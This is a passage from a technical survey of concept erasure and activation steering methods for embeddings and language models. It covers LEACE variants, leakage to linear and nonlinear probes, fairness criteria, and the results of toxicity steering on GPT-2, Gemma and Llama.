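When β is zero, the averages for patients with and without tubes can match both overall and within each diagnosis, but matching overall doesn't guarantee matching within each diagnosis. For example, tube patients could average 1 higher than other patients among those with collapsed lungs and 1 lower among those with healthy lungs. These differences would cancel in the overall averages if the two diagnoses were equally common.

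Equal overall means also make the diagnosis harder for linear classifiers. In the table, collapsed lungs average 10 higher than healthy ones among patients with the same tube status. But a patient with a collapsed lung and a tube averages only 4 higher than a healthy patient without one, and such pairs make up 64% of all comparisons between a collapsed and a healthy lung. If Δ is the gap between diagnoses at the same tube status, in standard deviations, the AUROC for these pairs is

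Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example Δ is 10/3, which gives 0.83, compared with 0.99 for patients with the same tube status.

### Task-conditional LEACE

He and colleagues' alternative is to equalise the means within each diagnosis and leave the overall means unequal. They call it task-conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE. It starts from a decomposition of the covariance between the embedding and the tube label:

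Cov(embedding, tube) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here q is the share of patients with a collapsed lung. For patients with collapsed and healthy lungs respectively, c₁ and c₀ are the covariances of the embedding with the tube label, ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the tube rates, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean embeddings. The last term is due to the diagnosis. LEACE removes the direction of the whole sum, while TC-LEACE removes the directions c₀ and c₁. In the example, c₀ and c₁ both point along the second coordinate, so TC-LEACE removes that coordinate and keeps the first, which distinguishes the diagnoses and adds no information about the tube.

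The calculation is ordinary LEACE, but the label is two numbers per patient, one for each diagnosis. The number for the patient's own diagnosis is 1 if they have a tube and 0 if they don't, minus the fraction of patients with that diagnosis who have a tube. The other number is zero. If 80% of patients with a collapsed lung have a tube, a patient with a collapsed lung gets 0.2 for that diagnosis with a tube and −0.8 without one. Erasing both numbers removes at most two dimensions from the embeddings.

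Fitting the edit requires both labels, but afterwards the hospital applies the same affine map to every image without knowing its diagnosis. Earlier methods were less convenient. Eid and colleagues fit a separate LEACE projection for each task label, use a predicted label to choose between them, and refit them every five epochs while training the encoder. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) also aligns groups within each label during training.

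### Results on chest X-rays

He and colleagues tested both edits on embeddings from three networks: RAD-DINO, trained on chest X-rays; BiomedCLIP, trained on biomedical images and text; and the general-purpose DINOv2. They fitted the edits, trained the attackers and tested them on different patients. The attackers, a logistic regression and a small neural network, also received the true diagnosis for attacks within a diagnosis. The table gives AUROCs for RAD-DINO.

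| | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, selected attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, an attack using only the embedding scored 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis, so the embedding would pass the usual audit. But among images with the same diagnosis, the tube could still be detected with a score of 0.771. The same audit would rank TC-LEACE as leakier than LEACE, although the two leaked about equally among images with the same diagnosis.

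TC-LEACE reduced the linear classifier's loss from 0.176 to 0.042. For a neural network, the loss was small with either edit (0.021 and 0.015). TC-LEACE therefore mainly helps partners who insist on a linear classifier. Either edit gives little protection to a hospital worried about a capable attacker.

The other two networks gave similar results. After LEACE, the neural attacker scored 0.723 within a diagnosis for DINOv2 and 0.731 for BiomedCLIP. TC-LEACE changed these scores by at most 0.01 and reduced the linear classifier's loss by about three quarters for both networks.

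TC-LEACE estimates one of its 768-dimensional directions from only about 100 images of healthy lungs with a tube. In a follow-up analysis, He and colleagues fitted the edits on the embeddings to be released, which a hospital can do if it has labels for them. Within a diagnosis, logistic regression then scored close to 0.5 on RAD-DINO after TC-LEACE. The neural attacker scored 0.655 after TC-LEACE and 0.740 after LEACE. These results are more encouraging for TC-LEACE, but the analysis has no matching figures for diagnostic accuracy.

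Another method did much worse. *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (2023) describes predicting each embedding from the patient's protected attributes and subtracting the prediction. In one set of chest X-ray embeddings, this reduced the AUROC for identifying sex from 0.979 to 0.507. But when He and colleagues used the method to hide the tube, the neural attacker's AUROC for detecting it within a diagnosis rose from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO, and from 0.803 to 0.946 for BiomedCLIP.

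In the two-coordinate example, this happens because the method subtracts (6, 6) from every tube patient's embedding. The subtraction equalises the second coordinate but lowers the first by 6, which gives the first coordinate exactly the averages in the table of means. The first coordinate, which revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis, now also reveals whether the patient has a tube. LEACE can't add information in this way, because it applies the same map to everyone without using the patient's own label.

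### Results on 85 pairs of facial attributes

The X-rays provide only one pair of task and hidden attribute. To vary the association, He and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photos with labels such as "smiling" and "wearing earrings". They tested 85 pairs with four general-purpose networks: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE. The size of β ranged from 0 to 0.68, and the association was strongest between smiling and high cheekbones.

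After LEACE, linear attackers given only new embeddings scored between 0.538 and 0.554 on average, while neural attackers scored between 0.863 and 0.903. Within task labels, the selected attackers averaged between 0.860 and 0.900. LEACE left at least 91.5% of the original within-label leakage, measured as AUROC above 0.5.

TC-LEACE helped linear classifiers only when the task and the hidden attribute were strongly associated. He et al. measured the loss in AUROC on pairs of people who differ in both the task label and the hidden attribute, where the theory predicts most of the damage. In the third of task-attribute pairs with the strongest association, LEACE lowered this AUROC by 0.031 to 0.039, and TC-LEACE reduced that loss by about two thirds. In the weakest third, TC-LEACE did very slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it removes up to two directions instead of one. The average improvement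 over all 85 task-attribute pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Leakage within labels was 0.004 to 0.009 lower with TC-LEACE than with LEACE.

Before applying LEACE, a hospital can predict how much it will reduce the performance of linear classifiers. A version of the formula above, using only measurements on unedited embeddings, predicted this loss with an average error of about 0.003 and explained 92% to 96% of its variation across pairs.

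### Preserving covariance with the task: SPLINCE

In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) try to protect the task in another way. Their method, SPLINCE, equalises the overall means as LEACE does, but also requires each coordinate to keep its covariance with the task label. It makes the smallest edit that does both. They report that it damages the main task less than competing methods on Bias in Bios and on Winobias, another test of gender bias.

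In the two-coordinate example, SPLINCE and LEACE keep the same number, the first coordinate minus the second, and differ only in the direction along which they place it. If the two coordinates vary independently and equally within each group, LEACE shrinks the gap between diagnoses in the first coordinate from 10 to about 5.2, while SPLINCE keeps it at 10. But SPLINCE also leaves a larger gap between tube and no tube within a diagnosis, 9.4 compared with about 4.9 for LEACE. The spread within each group is larger by the same factor, so the choice between the two methods makes no difference to a retrained linear classifier, just as with the choice between LEACE and simple deletion.

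Holstege and colleagues prove this for any two-valued attribute, provided that retraining reaches the optimum and uses no regularisation (a penalty on large weights). On the X-rays, He and colleagues found that the AUROC of retrained linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009 between the two methods. SPLINCE should therefore be most useful when later layers stay frozen or regularisation makes the scale of the vectors matter. It can't satisfy both constraints when the embedding's covariances with the task and with the attribute point in the same direction.

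SPLINCE keeps a linear task signal, so by the incompatibility result it must leave unequal means within at least one diagnosis. SPLINCE and LEACE both protect against a linear attacker who doesn't know the diagnosis. TC-LEACE protects against a linear attacker who knows the diagnosis, but it lets anyone infer what the diagnosis implies about the hidden attribute. If the hospital intends recipients to learn the diagnosis, TC-LEACE suits its purpose better.

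### Demographic parity and equalised odds

Fairness researchers face the same choice, between demographic parity and equalised odds. Demographic parity requires a classifier to give positive predictions to the same share of each group. Equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, requires this only among people with the same true outcome, so the groups have equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates. A perfect classifier always satisfies equalised odds, but it violates demographic parity whenever the outcome is more common in one group.

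Parikh, Petersen and colleagues connect these criteria to erasure in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026). If the vectors are independent of the group, every classifier that uses only them satisfies demographic parity. If they are independent of the group within each true label, every such classifier satisfies equalised odds. LEACE and TC-LEACE achieve only the linear versions of these conditions. LEACE makes a linear classifier's average score equal across groups, and TC-LEACE makes it equal across groups within each true label. Equal averages don't guarantee that the same share of each group scores above a threshold.

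Demographic parity forces a classifier to make errors, just as aligning domains with different shares of cats and dogs does. In the hospital example, if a classifier flags the same share of patients with and without a tube, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least 60%.

Parikh and colleagues trained models that approximately met each condition. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, the unconstrained model had an AUROC of 0.89, a demographic parity gap of 0.40 and an equalised odds gap of 0.28. Making the vectors nearly independent of the group reduced the parity gap to 0.04, but the odds gap rose to 0.40 and the AUROC fell to 0.79. Matching within labels reduced the odds gap to 0.08, with an AUROC of 0.86, but on a dataset about crime in different communities it raised the odds gap from 0.20 to 0.28.

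Matching within labels can also remove useful medical information. Parikh and colleagues point out that if one group's patients tend to be more severely ill, aligning the groups maps patients with different severity to the same vector. This may happen with chest tubes, since doctors are more likely to insert one when a large part of the lung has collapsed. Hiding the tube among patients with a collapsed lung could then also hide some information about severity.

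However, matching within labels still works when the disease rate in each group changes, as long as patients with the same diagnosis and tube status still look the same. Overall matching fails after such a change, as alignment in domain adaptation does when class proportions shift. If the hospital applies its LEACE edit at another site, where only half of the tube patients have a collapsed lung, the tube patients' average edited value falls from 2 to −1. Patients without a tube still average 2, so even the overall means no longer match.

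## Steering a language model away from toxic text

The aim of steering is for a language model to write less toxic text. There is usually nobody to hide toxicity from, whereas a hospital that hides an attribute wants to stop other people from reading it off the embeddings. A probe's failure to detect toxicity therefore matters only if the model's output changes too.

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step, its layers turn the text so far into activations, and the last layer's activation determines the probability of each possible next token. Activation steering edits these activations while the model runs, without changing its weights.

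### Why erasing toxicity can backfire

A model that can't distinguish toxic from non-toxic text may still generate toxic text, as Singh and colleagues point out. Suppose a model gives toxic words a probability of 1% after a harmless passage and 40% after an abusive one, and the log-odds change linearly as the activation moves between the two cases. LEACE, fitted on equal numbers of harmless and abusive passages, moves both activations to their midpoint, where the probability is 7.6%. If 95% of the passages in actual use are harmless, this raises the average probability from about 3% to 7.6%.

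The outcome also depends on the proportion of harmless to toxic passages in the fitting data. If 95% of the passages had been harmless, the common point would lie close to the harmless side, and the probability there would be 1.2%. Erasure can also remove information that helps a model behave well. For example, a chat model can hardly answer insults calmly if its activations no longer distinguish them from other messages.

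Steering moves the activations on the toxic side to the non-toxic mean and leaves the others unchanged, which in this example gives 1% after every passage. Singh and colleagues argue against erasure but did not measure its effect on toxicity, since their test did not include LEACE.

### How a mean shift overshoots

The simplest steering edit adds the non-toxic mean minus the toxic mean. This moves the toxic group's mean to the non-toxic mean but leaves the group's spread unchanged. Suppose one coordinate has mean 2 and standard deviation 2 in toxic text, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in non-toxic text. The shift subtracts 2, so a value of 6 goes to 4. The affine map x → (x − 2)/2 also corrects the spread, and it sends 6 to 2.

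The value 6 is two standard deviations above the toxic mean. The affine map moves it to two standard deviations above the non-toxic mean, which is not unusual for non-toxic text. The shift moves it to four standard deviations above that mean, where non-toxic text almost never falls. The shift also moves −2 to −4, far below the non-toxic range, while the affine map leaves it at −2.

*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) shows this with simulated data. It also plots the standard deviations of activation coordinates in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, which differ between toxic and non-toxic sentences. Values outside the usual range are risky because the later layers learned from ordinary activations.

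### The GPT-2 experiment

Singh and colleagues tested both of their edits on GPT-2 large (2019). They fitted the edits on online comments that people had labelled for toxicity, then generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts. At every step, they edited the last layer's activation if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. This rule worked better than using a trained classifier to decide when to edit.

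Perspective API, an automatic service, scored each continuation with the probability that a reader would find it toxic. The table gives the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts, and the toxicity probability. Singh and colleagues define toxicity probability as the share of continuations that score above 0.5, but on this benchmark it usually means the share of prompts with at least one such continuation, which fits the numbers better. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better. The first perplexity column uses a larger model to evaluate the continuations, and the second gives the edited model's perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text.

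| Edit | Edited activations | Highest toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of continuations | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.66 | 22.6 |
| Means | toxic side | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.00 | 22.72 |
| Means and covariances | toxic side | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Means | all | 0.28 | 0.11 | 32.4 | 23.65 |
| Means and covariances | all | 0.17 | 0.03 | 36.44 | 54.0 |

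Matching covariances as well as means reduced toxicity further but made the text somewhat less fluent. The gain looks smaller beside the fourth row, where a plain mean shift applied to every activation reduced toxicity about as much as the covariance map applied only to activations on the toxic side. The shift did slightly less damage on Wikipedia text, but its continuations were slightly less fluent. Part of the covariance map's advantage may therefore come from intervening more strongly, which a shift can also do.

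Applying the covariance map to every activation nearly eliminated toxicity but more than doubled the perplexity on Wikipedia. The one-coordinate example suggests why. The map (x − 2)/2 gives the toxic group the right spread but also halves the non-toxic group's spread, which was already right.

Most of the older methods in the comparison did better, but they needed further training or gradient calculations during generation. DExperts, which adjusts the model's predictions using two other models trained on toxic and non-toxic text, reached a toxicity probability of 0.02 with a perplexity of 27.15. Continued training on non-toxic text reached 0.09, the same as the covariance map, and PPLM, a gradient-based method, barely helped, at 0.24. Singh and colleagues took these figures from an earlier paper and did not rerun the methods.

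### Fitting on last tokens, editing every token

Singh and colleagues fitted the edits using one activation per comment, from its last token. This is a natural choice because an activation in such a model depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last one reflects the whole comment. During generation, however, they edited the activation at every step, usually in the middle of a sentence. They suggest that this mismatch may be a reason their edits fell short of the best methods.

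The edit makes the mean activations equal at the last token, but not necessarily at other positions. If the toxic and non-toxic means differ by 2 at the last token but by only 0.5 elsewhere, a shift fitted on last tokens moves a typical toxic mid-sentence activation 1.5 past the non-toxic mean. The covariance map depends on more statistics, so more of its estimates can be wrong at other positions.

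If the edit is made at the last layer, with only the linear output layer after it, adding a fixed vector raises or lowers each token's score by a fixed amount, whatever the text so far. The covariance map can vary these amounts with the context, which may explain its extra effect.

Rodríguez and colleagues instead average each sentence's activations over all its tokens, and found this more robust than using only the last token's. These averages have about the same mean as single-token activations but a smaller spread. The smaller spread doesn't affect a mean shift, but it can distort a map that rescales activations if averaging shrinks the toxic and non-toxic spreads by different factors.

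### One affine map per coordinate: Linear-AcT

Estimating a full covariance map takes a lot of data, so Rodríguez and colleagues treat each coordinate separately. Their method, Linear-AcT, sorts each coordinate's toxic and non-toxic values separately, pairs them by rank, and fits a line through the pairs by least squares. It works through the layers in order, fitting each map on activations that the earlier maps have already changed, much as concept scrubbing does. For toxicity, it edits only values within the range seen in the fitting data.

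The slope is the covariance of the paired values divided by the variance of the toxic values, as in *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026). Rodríguez and colleagues put the non-toxic values in the denominator, apparently by mistake, which would give a slope of 2 instead of ½ in the example above. With the correct slope, the line reproduces the non-toxic variance exactly if the two distributions have the same shape, and is otherwise slightly too flat. The fit does not use correlations between coordinates, so the result can still have the wrong covariance.

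Mean-AcT is the same procedure with the slope fixed at 1, so comparing the two isolates the effect of correcting the spread. Rodríguez and colleagues ran both on 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Edit | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 4.17% | 13.98 | 53.1% |
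| Gemma-2-2B | Mean-AcT | 0.54% | 14.21 | 51.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 14.79 | 51.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 5.80% | 9.06 | 65.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Mean-AcT | 1.38% | 9.56 | 64.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Linear-AcT | 1.35% | 9.56 | 64.5% |

Correcting the spread made no visible difference to toxicity. A difference would have been hard to see on Gemma, where a rate of 0.5% on 1,000 prompts is about five continuations. When a language model judged toxicity instead, the rates were higher, which made a difference easier to see, but the results were still similar. Mean-AcT scored 4.10% and Linear-AcT 4.14% on Gemma, and they scored 5.60% and 6.68% on Llama.

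Linear-AcT did better at adding a concept to the text. When Rodríguez and colleagues steered Gemma towards seven everyday concepts, Linear-AcT worked best at a strength of about 1, as the theory predicts, while Mean-AcT needed about 2.5. At its best strength, Linear-AcT produced the concept in 87% of sentences in the median case. On a test of truthfulness, Linear-AcT beat Mean-AcT by 0.9 percentage points on Gemma and 0.3 on Llama, though the gap on Llama is within the noise.

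Results from other groups are mixed. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, compared Linear-AcT with a mean shift at a single layer. When steering towards personality traits, Linear-AcT scored higher on Llama (82.9 against 75.2) and Qwen (81.6 against 77.2), but slightly lower on Gemma. When steering towards emotions, it scored lower on all three models, including Gemma (51.6 against 78.9). Each score is the best the method reached while its text stayed fluent and relevant.

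Xenos and colleagues still add a single vector, but they first use second moments to remove the parts of it that lie along directions in which other concepts vary more than the target concept does. In one test, they drew about 90% of the fitting examples from one cluster of topics. An unfiltered mean difference then pointed largely towards that cluster, and its steering score fell by 46%, compared with 12% for the filtered vector. Their method beat the other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and task, although toxicity was not among the tasks. Covariances can evidently help in choosing a direction even when the edit does not match them.

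The choice of examples matters as well. Dixon and colleagues gave more weight to the comments that best represent toxicity, which they estimated from how strongly each comment would affect a model in training. They applied these weights to Linear-AcT and to LinEAS, a method that uses the same kind of map for each coordinate but trains the maps for all layers together. On prompts that invite toxicity, a language-model judge found the following shares of toxic continuations:

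| Model | No edit | Linear-AcT | Linear-AcT, weighted | LinEAS | LinEAS, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.7% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.3% | 7.1% | 6.4% | 4.7% | 3.9% |

All four columns use the same family of maps, but the shares on Llama range from 3.9% to 7.1%. With Linear-AcT, weighting reduced Llama's MMLU score from 56.2% to 27.6%, which is close to guessing. Weighted LinEAS kept it at 55.4%.

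### Exchanging one concept for another: MidSteer

A mean shift adds the same vector to every activation, whether or not the activation is related to toxicity. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the size of the edit depend on how much of the unwanted concept is present.

Let c₁ be the covariance of the activation with the label of the source concept, here toxicity, and c₂ its covariance with the label of the target concept. Each of these vectors points from the overall mean towards the concept's mean. MidSteer is the smallest affine edit after which the covariance with the source label equals c₂. For one pair of concepts it works out as

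x → x + (c₂ − c₁) · w·(x − E[X]) / (w·c₁), where w = Σ⁻¹c₁

When c₂ = 0, MidSteer is the same as LEACE, which only subtracts along c₁. Otherwise, MidSteer also adds the same amount along c₂. If the two concepts are equally common, the edit moves the source mean exactly to the target mean and leaves the overall mean unchanged.

Toxic and non-toxic text together make up any dataset, so if non-toxic text is the target, c₂ = −c₁ and the edit reflects every activation through the overall mean along the concept direction. This moves toxic activations to the non-toxic side, but it also moves non-toxic ones to the toxic side. Gaintseva and colleagues call this edit LEACE-Switch. When they used it in an image generator to turn horses into motorcycles, prompts for motorcycles began to produce horses. MidSteer, with separate labels for the two concepts, turned horses into motorcycles, and prompts for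 motorcycles still produced motorcycles.

The toxicity experiment used helpfulness as the target and gave toxic prompts to Llama-2-7B-chat. Without an edit, the model's average toxicity score was 0.371. MidSteer lowered it to 0.309 at strength 3 and 0.281 at strength 5, without reducing helpfulness. LEACE-Switch lowered it only to about 0.345 at either strength. The paper's "vanilla steering" left it at 0.369 at strength 3 and 0.380 at strength 5, and at strength 5 it also cut the score for handling unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11.

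This experiment is better evidence for MidSteer's choice of direction than for matching statistics. The covariance condition holds only at strength 1. At strength 5, if the two concepts are equally common, MidSteer moves the average toxic activation past the helpful mean by four times the distance between the two means. The experiment also doesn't show that MidSteer beats a mean shift, because vanilla steering here subtracts a multiple of the activation's component along the difference of means.

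### Clustered maps against a single vector

Toxic comments include threats, insults, obscenities and attacks on groups. If their activations lie in different regions, each region may need its own shift. CHaRS, a method published in 2026 by Abdullaev and colleagues, works like this:

1. Divide the toxic activations into clusters, and the non-toxic activations likewise.
2. Pair the clusters with a transport plan, which favors short distances and may split one cluster's share between several others.
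3. Give each toxic cluster a displacement, from its centre to the average of the centres it is paired with.
4. During generation, move each activation by a mixture of these displacements, with more weight on the nearest clusters.

Makarov (2026) proves in *One Vector or Many?* that the average displacement, weighted by toxic cluster size, always equals the difference of means. Suppose three quarters of the toxic activations are at 0 and a quarter at 8, while three quarters of the non-toxic ones are at 2 and a quarter at 4. Matching the clusters by size gives displacements of +2 and −4, whose weighted average is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 0.5. The difference of means is also 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. Any other plan changes the two displacements but not their weighted average.

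A clustered map can therefore differ from a mean shift only if an activation's weights differ from the cluster sizes. They barely differ under the default settings in the CHaRS code, which use four clusters of whole comments. The cluster centres are all about equally far from any single token, so every token receives nearly the same mixture. Makarov found that the average shift was within 3% of the plain mean shift. At strength 2 (strength 1 adds one full difference of means), the two edits produced identical continuations for about half the prompts. When both edited every layer, CHaRS was also statistically equivalent to Mean-AcT in all eight tests of toxicity and perplexity. Makarov did not repeat the task on which Abdullaev and colleagues report their most extensive results.

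Makarov then built a more selective version, with 32 clusters of individual tokens and nearly all the weight on the closest clusters. He tested it on Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B with 3,000 toxic prompts. Since a stronger push lowers both toxicity and fluency, he compared the clustered map's perplexity with that of the mean shift at the strength that gave the same toxicity. The table shows differences from the mean shift for maps at strength 3. Negative numbers favour the clustered map.

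| Map | Gemma: toxicity, equal strength | Gemma: perplexity, matched toxicity | Granite: toxicity, equal strength | Granite: perplexity, matched toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHaRS defaults | +2% | −1.4% | +1% | −0.3% |
| Selective, 4 clusters | −31% | −2.9% | −18% | +1.9% |
| Selective, 32 clusters | −39% | −7.2% | −61% | −12.5% |
| Nearly constant, 32 clusters | −30% | −2.0% | −29% | −7.5% |

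The selective map with 32 clusters was clearly the most effective at this strength. On Granite, 30 of the 3,000 continuations scored as toxic, compared with 128 after the mean shift and about 615 without an edit. The mean shift needed a strength of about 3.7 on Gemma and 4.4 on Granite to reach the same average toxicity. At strength 1, the maps did not differ significantly. The advantage thus appears only with strong steering, which also makes the model worse on harmless prompts. At strength 3, every map raised perplexity on these prompts by 23% to 37%.

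The map in the last row of the table casts some doubt on the idea behind clustering. It uses the same 32 clusters but spreads the weights so evenly that nearly every token gets the same push. It still left about 30% less toxicity than the mean shift, so much of the benefit may come from a better single vector. Makarov also points out that the classifier used for these toxicity scores was trained on the same collection of comments as the maps. Two other classifiers confirmed the selective map's advantage on Granite, but only one of them did on Gemma, where it measured a 9% reduction instead of 39%.

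In these experiments, correcting spreads or treating regions separately has helped with some tasks and at high steering strengths. At the moderate strengths where text quality drops least, no published result shows that a more complex map clearly reduces toxicity more than a well-chosen mean shift.

### What a probe can read and what the model writes

Steering papers often report probe accuracy alongside generated text, but either can change without the other. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, measured both for traits such as sycophancy and apathy. Their edit uses a conceptor, a filter fitted to the covariance of activations that show the trait. The edit shrinks each direction according to how much those activations vary along it, then doubles all distances from their mean. At the settings they tested, the doubling outweighed the filter, so distances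 grew along every direction, by a factor of 1.66 even along the most strongly filtered one.

Linear probes recovered the trait with 89.3% accuracy both before and after the filter. Apart from finite-sample effects, the accuracy could not change, because the filter is invertible and a new probe can adjust its weights to compensate. LEACE reduced the accuracy to 66.3% on new questions. Razdan and Balamurugan generated no text after LEACE, so they did not measure how erasure would affect the model's behaviour.

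For generated text, the full edit and a version that kept the doubling but dropped the fitted covariance filter produced different responses in 285 of 480 pairs. Yet the filter had no consistent effect on the traits. Across twelve combinations of model and trait, its average effect ranged from −4.75 to +5.25 on a 100-point scale, and every confidence interval included zero. The filter was weak at these settings, so a stronger one might still matter. Comparing the full edit only with the unedited model would not have separated the filter's effect from that of the doubling.

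In the GPT-2 experiment, adding the same vector to every activation lowered the toxicity probability from 0.25 to 0.11, even though a new linear probe can detect toxicity exactly as well as before.

Toxicity scores for the generated text can also mislead, because broken text is rarely toxic. When Makarov used the blurrier transport plan from the CHaRS code in the selective map, toxicity on Granite at strength 2 fell by a further 36%, but the text began to repeat itself. At strength 3 it broke into fragments. Perplexity did not reliably reveal the problem, since a loop of short words is easy to predict. On Gemma, perplexity fell from 7.0 to 6.5 between strengths 2 and 3, even though the text got worse. The failure was immediately visible in a count of repeated phrases.

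## How much nonlinear probes recover from language-model activations

When two groups have the same mean and covariance but different distributions, how much a nonlinear probe recovers depends on the activations. Avitan and colleagues measured this in 13 language models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 27 billion parameters.

The researchers took activations from the middle layer of each of 13 models and tried to erase three concepts, one at a time: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the gender of the person in a biography, and whether a response is safe. This gave 39 settings.

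### Leakage, damage and coverage

For each setting, Avitan and colleagues drew 12,000 examples and fitted the erasers on 7,200 of them. They then trained a new probe, a small neural network with 128 hidden units, on the edited activations and measured its accuracy on 2,400 other examples. The no-information baseline is the share of examples with the most common label.

To measure collateral damage, each setting also has a control concept that the edit should preserve. The control is profession when the target is gender, helpfulness when the target is safety, and answer preference when the target is sycophancy. A damage budget of 3 points lets accuracy on the control concept fall by up to 3 percentage points, for example from 80% to 77%.

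Many of the erasers work in rounds, and later rounds tend to remove more of the concept and do more damage. Avitan and colleagues report the round with leakage closest to zero among those within the budget. If every round exceeds the budget, the method has no result for that setting. A method's coverage is the number of settings in which it has a result, and its average leakage includes only those settings.

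A method can therefore get a low average because the hard settings are excluded from it. In a parallel test on celebrity photos, the control concepts were the attributes most closely related to the erased one. At the 3-point budget, average leakage was 0.0 for Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, and 2.6 for MANCE++, the full version of Avitan and colleagues' own method. But Obliviator stayed within the budget for only 15 of the 40 attributes, compared with 34 for MANCE++.

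The next table gives the language-model results at the 3-point budget. "At chance" means within half a point of the baseline. INLP is iterative nullspace projection, and MANCE+ and MANCE++ apply one or both of the simpler edits before MANCE.

| Method | Average leakage (points) | Settings covered, of 39 | Settings at chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 39 | 5 |
| INLP | 13.8 | 39 | 7 |
| LEACE + covariance step | 8.9 | 38 | 16 |
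| Obliviator | 4.0 | 39 | 13 |
| MANCE | 2.0 | 39 | 20 |
| MANCE+ (LEACE first) | 1.0 | 39 | 25 |
| MANCE++ (LEACE and covariance step first) | 0.0 | 37 | 32 |

Equalising the means thus left a lot of information that a nonlinear probe could recover. The paper is inconsistent about Obliviator, since another of its tables shows the method covering 13 settings with no leakage. The results for individual settings, such as 24.6 points of gender leakage on Mistral-7B, support the figures above.

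### Removing two directions of unequal variance

The covariance step takes activations that LEACE has already edited, computes the difference between the two groups' covariance matrices, and deletes the two directions in which the groups' variances differ most. This halved the average leakage, so differences in variance evidently account for much of what the probe recovered after LEACE.

However, it doesn't test full covariance matching. Even when the concept has only two values, the covariances of the two groups of vectors can differ in thousands of directions if the vectors have thousands of coordinates. Suppose both groups are normally distributed with the same mean, and the variance along each of 20 independent directions is 1 in one group and 4 in the other. The best probe is right about 98% of the time, and deleting two of the directions lowers its accuracy by only about half a point.

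Avitan and colleagues report that deleting more than two directions didn't reduce leakage further and began to harm the control concepts. Perhaps the remaining differences in covariance were small, or too hard to estimate from about 7,000 examples. Singh and colleagues' map might behave differently, because it rescales directions instead of deleting them.

Simai and colleagues tested that map on a smaller scale. They took Qwen2.5-7B's activations for toxic and non-toxic prompts, applied several steering edits, and trained new probes to tell whether the original prompt was toxic. The probes were right 86.8% of the time on untouched activations, 99.2% after a mean shift, and 71.3% after matching both means and covariances. Chance was 50%, but a prompt's topic alone predicted its toxicity 71.4% of the time, so matching both seems to have worked well.

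But the map is invertible, so an adversary who knows it can undo it. Probes trained after this inversion were 84.9% accurate. If the adversary applied the same inverse to every activation, the inversion added no information, so the earlier probes must have missed much of what was still there. In the gender experiment on Llama, full matching had made the original label easier to recover than before the edit. Two experiments with opposite results are weak evidence of how full covariance matching would have done in the 39 settings.

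### Differences between the concepts

The averages conceal large differences between the three concepts. The figures for MANCE++ here are for the 5-point budget.

| Concept | Leakage after LEACE | After LEACE + covariance step | After MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 13.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Gender | 20.4 | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| Safety | 22.2 | 11.5 | 0.2 |

Linear edits were enough for sycophancy, although LEACE alone often was not. On Mistral-7B, LEACE left 37 points of leakage, while INLP and the covariance step, which both delete more directions than LEACE does, each left less than half a point.

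Safety leaked the most after LEACE, but MANCE++ could remove it without much harm to helpfulness. When helpfulness could fall by at most 1 point, MANCE++ reduced probe accuracy to chance on 11 of the 13 models. Gender was the hardest concept to remove without much harm to profession accuracy. MANCE++ reduced probe accuracy to chance on 3 models when profession accuracy could fall by at most 1 point, and on 12 when it could fall by 5. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it left 21.5 points of gender leakage with a 1-point limit and 0.8 with a 3-point limit.

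The likely reason is that gender and profession are related, so an edit that removes one tends to damage the other. The celebrity photos are a more extreme case. At the 3-point budget, MANCE++ removed all measured leakage about whether the person was male when the controls were unrelated attributes such as narrow eyes. But it left 37.3 points, the same as LEACE, when the controls were closely related attributes such as lipstick, heavy makeup and beards.

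### Probe-guided edits: MANCE

MANCE doesn't specify in advance which statistics to match. It trains a nonlinear probe, edits the activations to make that probe less successful, and repeats this for 60 rounds. It also tries to keep the edited activations similar to ones that the language model produces naturally. Each round has five steps:

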